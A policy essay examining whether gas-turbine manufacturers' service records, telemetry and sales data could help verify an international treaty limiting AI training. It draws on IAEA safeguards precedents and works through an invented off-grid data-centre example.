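Sanctions cut GE off from its turbines in Russia, whereas an agreement to limit AI would need manufacturers to stay connected to the turbines at AI data centres and pass on some of what they learn. Although no treaty limits AI training yet, several groups of researchers have worked out how governments could check compliance with one. They have many ideas about electricity and a few about suppliers, but they seem to have overlooked service contracts and turbine telemetry.

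### What the proposals say about power and suppliers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has written a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues propose finding the chips by combining sales records from chip and server makers with inspections, satellite images, interviews and power monitoring. They expect power monitoring to help only with clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. However, electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share it more easily.

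The interviews they propose come closest to service records. They would question cooling technicians, hardware vendors, and the people who build and maintain data centres. A turbine engineer would fit in this group, though they don't mention one. They cite telemetry as a precedent, but they mean the missile-test data that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share under the START I treaty.

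*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main ways to check an agreement, including security features in chips, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. It lists "information from data center suppliers" separately, among 15 methods that can't work alone because they cover too little or are too easy to evade. This information includes suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents, which could reveal a hidden data centre through its specialised components. An order for turbines might count, but it would show only what somebody bought.

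Scher and Thiergart suggest watching off-grid generation as well as the grid. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much electricity, so a state might be able to generate it in secret. They also propose comparing a data centre's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. In an emergency shutdown, they think a verifier who knew about a data centre's on-site generation could use its power draw to confirm that it was off. They don't mention turbine manufacturers as a source of that knowledge, though a manufacturer would be an obvious one.

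An earlier proposal, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), considered getting grid data through espionage or measuring devices, and using customs data to track key components across borders.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals, including all of these, into categories. It has no category for service contracts or turbine telemetry. Because it groups similar measures together, a broader category could include a passing mention, but none of the eight proposals seems to develop the idea.

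### How the IAEA gets data it can trust

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has used remote monitoring for decades. The American Nuclear Society has counted 1,563 IAEA cameras, 24,800 seals and 137 remotely monitored facilities. The IAEA calls its aim "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that shows whether anybody diverted material while inspectors were away.

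The IAEA's cameras record much less often than a turbine's sensors. Nuclear Engineering International describes a trial at the Mochovce nuclear plant in Slovakia in which cameras took a picture every five minutes and the agency downloaded the data daily. According to the IAEA, still pictures save battery power and are easier to analyse than film. GE Vernova receives some turbine readings every second. So manufacturers already collect more than enough data for a verifier, but the owner of a data centre might have a reason to falsify it.

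The IAEA generally installs its own cameras and seals, while a turbine's sensors belong to the plant's owner. In Iran, a metal seal protected the memory compartment of each camera. According to IranWire, the seal has a serial number on the outside and unique markings on the inside, which inspectors record beforehand. They later take the seal back to headquarters and check whether the markings have changed. The on-site monitor that collects a turbine's readings doesn't normally need such a seal, because the owner uses it to catch faults and so wants accurate readings.

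The agency also needs to know that nobody has altered the data on its way to headquarters. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, recommends encryption and digital signatures. A signature is a code that the device calculates from the message and a secret key, so a changed message no longer matches its signature. But if a turbine's on-site monitor signed the readings, the owner could change them between the sensor and the monitor, and the signature would still be valid. The signing device would therefore have to be inside a sealed sensor.

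The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests a similar approach, using power meters that detect tampering and can prove remotely that their readings are genuine and their casing has stayed intact. The proposed meters are for individual chips, but a verifier could put the same kind of device on a generator's output cable.

Gaps in monitoring data matter more to the IAEA than to a turbine manufacturer. *Ahaus Field Test Remote Data Transmission Phase II* (1998) says the most important requirement for remote monitoring is that authentic data reach headquarters without loss. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) adds that devices have to work unattended for the whole period between inspections, such as three months. Some electronic seals also send routine messages about their own condition, so a missing message is a warning. A manufacturer probably logs when a turbine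 stops sending data, but it has little reason to find out who caused the gap as long as the readings resume.

The agency can also send inspectors to look into a discrepancy. The American Nuclear Society reports 3,011 inspections and similar checks, which took 13,612 days in the field. A turbine manufacturer's engineers visit when the owner hires them, and they have no right to search the building next door.

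All of this depends on the host country's cooperation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA needs its member states' consent and can't enforce anything alone, and that an AI agency would have the same problem.

### Iran's missing recordings

In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from many of the agency's cameras, including those in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The cameras kept running, and Iran held the recordings and said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. While that arrangement lasted, the agency could still hope to reconstruct what had happened.

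In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran, Iran removed 27 cameras. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would lose the ability to restore its continuity of knowledge. The IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made. Putting the cameras back could not have recovered the records for the missing months. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they could no longer use their records to rule out that some centrifuges had gone to a secret plant.

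The seals and signatures couldn't prevent this, because they make a recording hard to falsify but don't stop the host country from withholding it or taking the camera down. The IAEA did at least know when the gap began and who caused it, which is more than a verifier could be sure of after a turbine's ordinary internet connection failed.

A much shorter gap could matter at an AI data centre. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 10^24 operations in one training run. By their figures, 100,000 H100s could perform that many in about three hours at full theoretical speed, or seven hours at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A service engineer would have little reason to worry about a gap that long in a turbine's telemetry.

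A verifier could use gas meter readings to fill some gaps in turbine data, because the meter keeps recording during those gaps. At 130 MW, seven hours of training would use about 900 MWh. If the data centre had agreed to pause its work and its turbines were supposed to be off, the month's gas bill would clearly show the run. In a normal month, 900 MWh would be only 1% of the site's electricity, which could be mistaken for meter error. If the site switched its chips from serving users to training a model, its total electricity use might not change.

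### Enercon's silent turbines

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network belonging to the American company Viasat. The German manufacturer Enercon, which used the network to monitor its wind turbines, lost its remote link to about 5,800 of them, with a total capacity of about 11 GW. The turbines kept generating under automatic control. Restoring the links took weeks, partly because many turbines needed a new modem.

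When Enercon's satellite link went down, a verifier could have wrongly concluded from the missing data that 11 GW of wind power had stopped overnight, or that the owners of thousands of turbines were cheating, though none of them had interfered with the connection. Grid meters didn't depend on the link, so they could show that the turbines were still generating.

An AI agreement would therefore need a rule for gaps in the data before the first one occurred. The manufacturer could record when the data stopped, what it knew about the cause and when the data returned, and the site could have a second link that didn't share equipment with the first. If both links failed, an inspector could visit within a day or two. Hackers would cause some gaps, and without such a rule a government could blame them for every gap.

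### Checking a declared site

The following data centre and all its figures are invented. It has no grid connection and ten gas turbines of 40 MW each. The operator declares 160,000 H100s and an average load of 200 MW for November 2026. Over the month's 720 hours, that is a declared use of 144,000 MWh. Six turbines run at a time, at about 35 MW each, in a rotation that gives all ten equal running hours.

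| Record (invented) | Who has it | November figure | Turbine output it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use | Operator | 144,000 MWh | 150,000 MWh, after adding 6,000 MWh for the plant's own use and battery losses |
| Generator telemetry | Manufacturer | 151,200 MWh | 151,200 MWh |
| Gas bill | Gas company | 1,450,000 GJ | 152,600 MWh |
| Running hours | Manufacturer | 4,320 turbine-hours | At most 172,800 MWh |

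The gas calculation uses a heat rate of 9,500 kJ/kWh, or 9.5 GJ per MWh, measured in a test before the agreement began. The first three estimates are within 2% of one another. The running hours give only an upper limit on the load, because no turbine can average more than 40 MW.

Overhaul dates provide a slower check. The plant opened at the start of May 2025. Each turbine runs 60% of the time, so it should reach its 8,000-hour combustor inspection after about 18 months, in November 2026. If the manufacturer's engineers had already done all ten inspections by May 2026 because the turbines had reached 8,000 hours, about nine turbines would have been running at a time instead of six, since a year has only 8,760 hours. The operator would need to explain the difference.

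Suppose the operator adds a secret hall that draws 40 MW all month, or 28,800 MWh, and alters the telemetry to hide it. The turbines actually generate 180,000 MWh and burn 1,710,000 GJ of gas, which is 19% more gas than they would need for the generation shown in the telemetry. They also generate more electricity than is possible in 4,320 turbine-hours, so a seventh turbine must have run for part of the month. Its hours would appear on the manufacturer's invoice unless the operator falsified those as well.

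A better way to cheat would be to power the secret hall through a buried cable from a neighbouring factory, because every record in the table would still be true. Inspectors would therefore have to rule out a second supply. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, which compares a nuclear plant with its design during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. At a data centre, inspectors would also look for hidden cables.

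The measurement error could also conceal a small secret cluster. An error of two per cent in 151,200 MWh corresponds to an average of 4.2 MW, enough to run about 3,400 H100s and their cooling. That is more than 200 times the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

The number of chips is harder to confirm than the energy. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that busy H100 servers draw about 80% of their rated power. At that level, with a fifth added for cooling and other overheads, 160,000 H100s draw 200 MW, which matches the declaration. But 128,000 at full power would match it equally well. An operator could also idle some of the declared chips and use the electricity for undeclared ones, so somebody would have to count the chips to confirm the number.

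### Whether the declared chips are training

Turbine output follows the data centre's load quite closely if nothing buffers the load. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) simulates a plant with only gas turbines, whose output mirrored the load of the AI training it powered. A verifier might hope to recognise training from that pattern.

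*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that recognises AI training from swings in power use. The swings come about once a second, in a regular rhythm that drifts as chips heat up or slow down, and the program tracks the drift. In simulations, it recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

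An operator can disguise the rhythm by greatly varying the amount of work in each step. The strongest version of this method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the program still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

Ordinary turbine telemetry would probably be too slow for this. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs at least two readings a second, while GE Vernova and Mitsubishi routinely collect one a second at best. The method also assumes that nothing smooths the power between the chips and the meter, but a large battery would. A verifier would therefore want its own fast meter between the battery and the servers. The results come from simulated data centres, so the researchers still have to show that the method works at a real one, where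 other machinery with a regular cycle could set off false alarms.

### Looking for a hidden site

Supplier data is much weaker evidence when nobody has declared the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that existing methods can mostly find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if the owner isn't trying to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. That threshold is based on a single analysis of satellite images, in which a program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

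Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also point out that the owner of a data centre of any size can fairly easily escape power monitoring by generating power off the grid.

Although off-grid data centres need generators, generator manufacturers probably can't help detect the smaller sites. One Titan 130, the 13 MW turbine model at Southaven, could power 10,000 H100-equivalents. The owner of a secret data centre would presumably leave the turbine disconnected from the manufacturer's monitoring, and any telemetry the manufacturer did receive would look like that of a factory running day and night.

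A site of 100,000 H100s would need about ten Titan 130s, plus spares. An order of that size from an unfamiliar company with no known factory or power station would be a decent lead. Sales records are more useful than telemetry here, because a lead only has to give an inspector a reason to look. Customs data could add imported turbines. But the buyer could split the order between several companies, buy used turbines or go through a packager. A state that wanted to hide a data centre could also power it from one of its own power stations.

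A large factory is another possible hiding place. Parshall looked for American industrial sites where 20,000 H100s, which would draw about 32 MW, would amount to no more than a fifth of the site's own electricity use. There are only about fifty, including refineries, steel mills and chemical plants, and about half of them generate their own power. A manufacturer that monitored a refinery's turbines would see the extra 32 MW only as part of the total. To find it, an investigator would have to compare the refinery's electricity with the fuel it burned, the power it sold and the amount it refined. With only about fifty candidates, it might be quicker to inspect them all.

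Parshall expects that grid data and random inspections could find much smaller clusters in the United States, but leaves off-grid power for later work. Turbine records could fill part of that gap, mainly by showing inspectors where large turbines are.

The manufacturer's engineers may be more useful than its data. Baker and colleagues argue that attempts to evade one check often expose the owner to another, because hiding a data centre takes specialised contractors who might talk. Ten turbines running almost continuously would need about ten combustor inspections a year. Engineers visiting for each inspection could see that the site wasn't a factory, unless the owner had trained its own staff to do the work, as some Russian companies did. A whistleblower programme that rewarded service engineers for reporting undeclared data centres wouldn't need telemetry.

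Supplier data can add much confidence about a declared site that has its own turbines. It can produce a few leads on hidden sites of around 100,000 H100-equivalents and very few on those of around 10,000. A lack of leads is therefore very weak evidence that there are no hidden sites.

### The best case for using it

The strongest argument for using supplier data is that it already exists. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the technical methods they describe need years of research first, and the UN's advisers expect advanced security features in chips would take a few years to reach enough of the world's computers. A manufacturer could send a verifier last month's output figures as soon as the owner and the law allowed it.

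It could also send figures from before the agreement, when the owner had little reason to falsify them. A meter that a verifier installs later cannot provide that baseline. A government that expects to negotiate an agreement in a few years could ask manufacturers now to keep these records longer than usual.

In the invented example, the operator, the manufacturer and the gas company each kept a separate record, and the manufacturer and the gas company based their bills on theirs. To defeat the comparison, the operator would have to falsify all three records consistently. It would need accomplices to do that, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

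The data also reveals little about the AI itself, since inspectors can't learn a model's design or training data from a monthly energy total. They can use it to roughly estimate how much computing power a company has. Some developers and governments want to keep that secret, but they would probably rather disclose it than let inspectors look at their code.

Such data could cover a fair share of new sites. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), about 30% of planned American data centre capacity is due to have its own generation, nearly three quarters of it powered by natural gas. On-site gas plants would therefore supply a little over a fifth of planned capacity, though developers won't build everything they have planned, and some of the plants will use engines or fuel cells instead of turbines.

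This evidence would work best for verifying a pause, because the verifier would only have to confirm that the turbines were off, the gas meter had almost stopped and no other power supply entered the site.

### The best case against it

One argument against relying on supplier data is that it would be available mainly where the verifier could have something better. An operator that agreed to share its turbine telemetry could also agree to a sealed meter on the data centre's supply. The meter would belong to the verifier, sign its own readings and work on grid power too. It would also avoid most of the legal trouble over contracts that forbid a manufacturer to name its customer. An operator or government that refused the meter would probably refuse to share the telemetry as well, and the owner can disconnect the turbine or the host state can ban the link.

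That argument is good for the long run, but it is less convincing for the first year or two of an agreement, before anyone has built and installed the meters, and it doesn't apply to past records. It still suggests that supplier data should be a second source at declared sites, and that an agreement would be fragile if it depended on supplier data.

The more serious objection is that reporting could cut off the data it relies on. Turbine owners buy monitoring because it warns them of faults. If the same readings also went to a government, some owners would cancel, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 data centres have monitored turbines and three of them are breaking the rules. After reporting begins, ten cancel, including those three. The manufacturer then has data on only the 20 compliant data centres, and a careless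 verifier could mistake this for evidence that the agreement is working.

Nobody has tested how turbine owners would react to suppliers' data being used as evidence. Owners with a long-term service agreement might have to renegotiate it to cancel the manufacturer's monitoring, and a data centre without a grid connection would need the manufacturer's warnings more than most power stations do. Still, Russian operators have managed without GE's monitoring since 2023, and an AI company could afford to hire its own specialists. Other owners might switch to an independent service firm or buy their next turbines from a manufacturer in a country outside the AI agreement.

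Manufacturers would have their own reasons to object. They depend on service revenue, and customers might trust them less if their engineers seemed to be working for a foreign government. If customers disconnected their turbines, manufacturers would have less data for recognising faults, and owners who had nothing to do with AI could have more breakdowns.

An agreement could avoid much of this at declared sites by making the connection compulsory. An owner that cancelled would then be breaking the agreement, and the verifier would know the same day. To give honest owners less to worry about, the report could be a monthly energy total for each site, and the manufacturer would keep the detailed readings private unless the totals disagreed.

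The chance of being caught also has to be high enough to deter. Parshall gives a simple rule for this, under which cheating pays only if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If an owner expects to gain three times as much from a secret training run as it would lose from the penalty, the chance of being caught has to be at least 75% to deter it. Voluntary monitoring can't provide that, because an owner who plans to cheat can cancel the monitoring.

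Compulsory connection wouldn't work for hidden sites, because the verifier doesn't know which turbines to connect. A government could require it for every large turbine in the country, but that would put thousands of factories and power stations under surveillance to find a few possible data centres. For turbines outside declared sites, a verifier would probably do better to ask manufacturers only for sales records and the locations of their service visits. Owners would then have less reason to disconnect, and the telemetry would still exist if an inspector later had grounds to ask for it.
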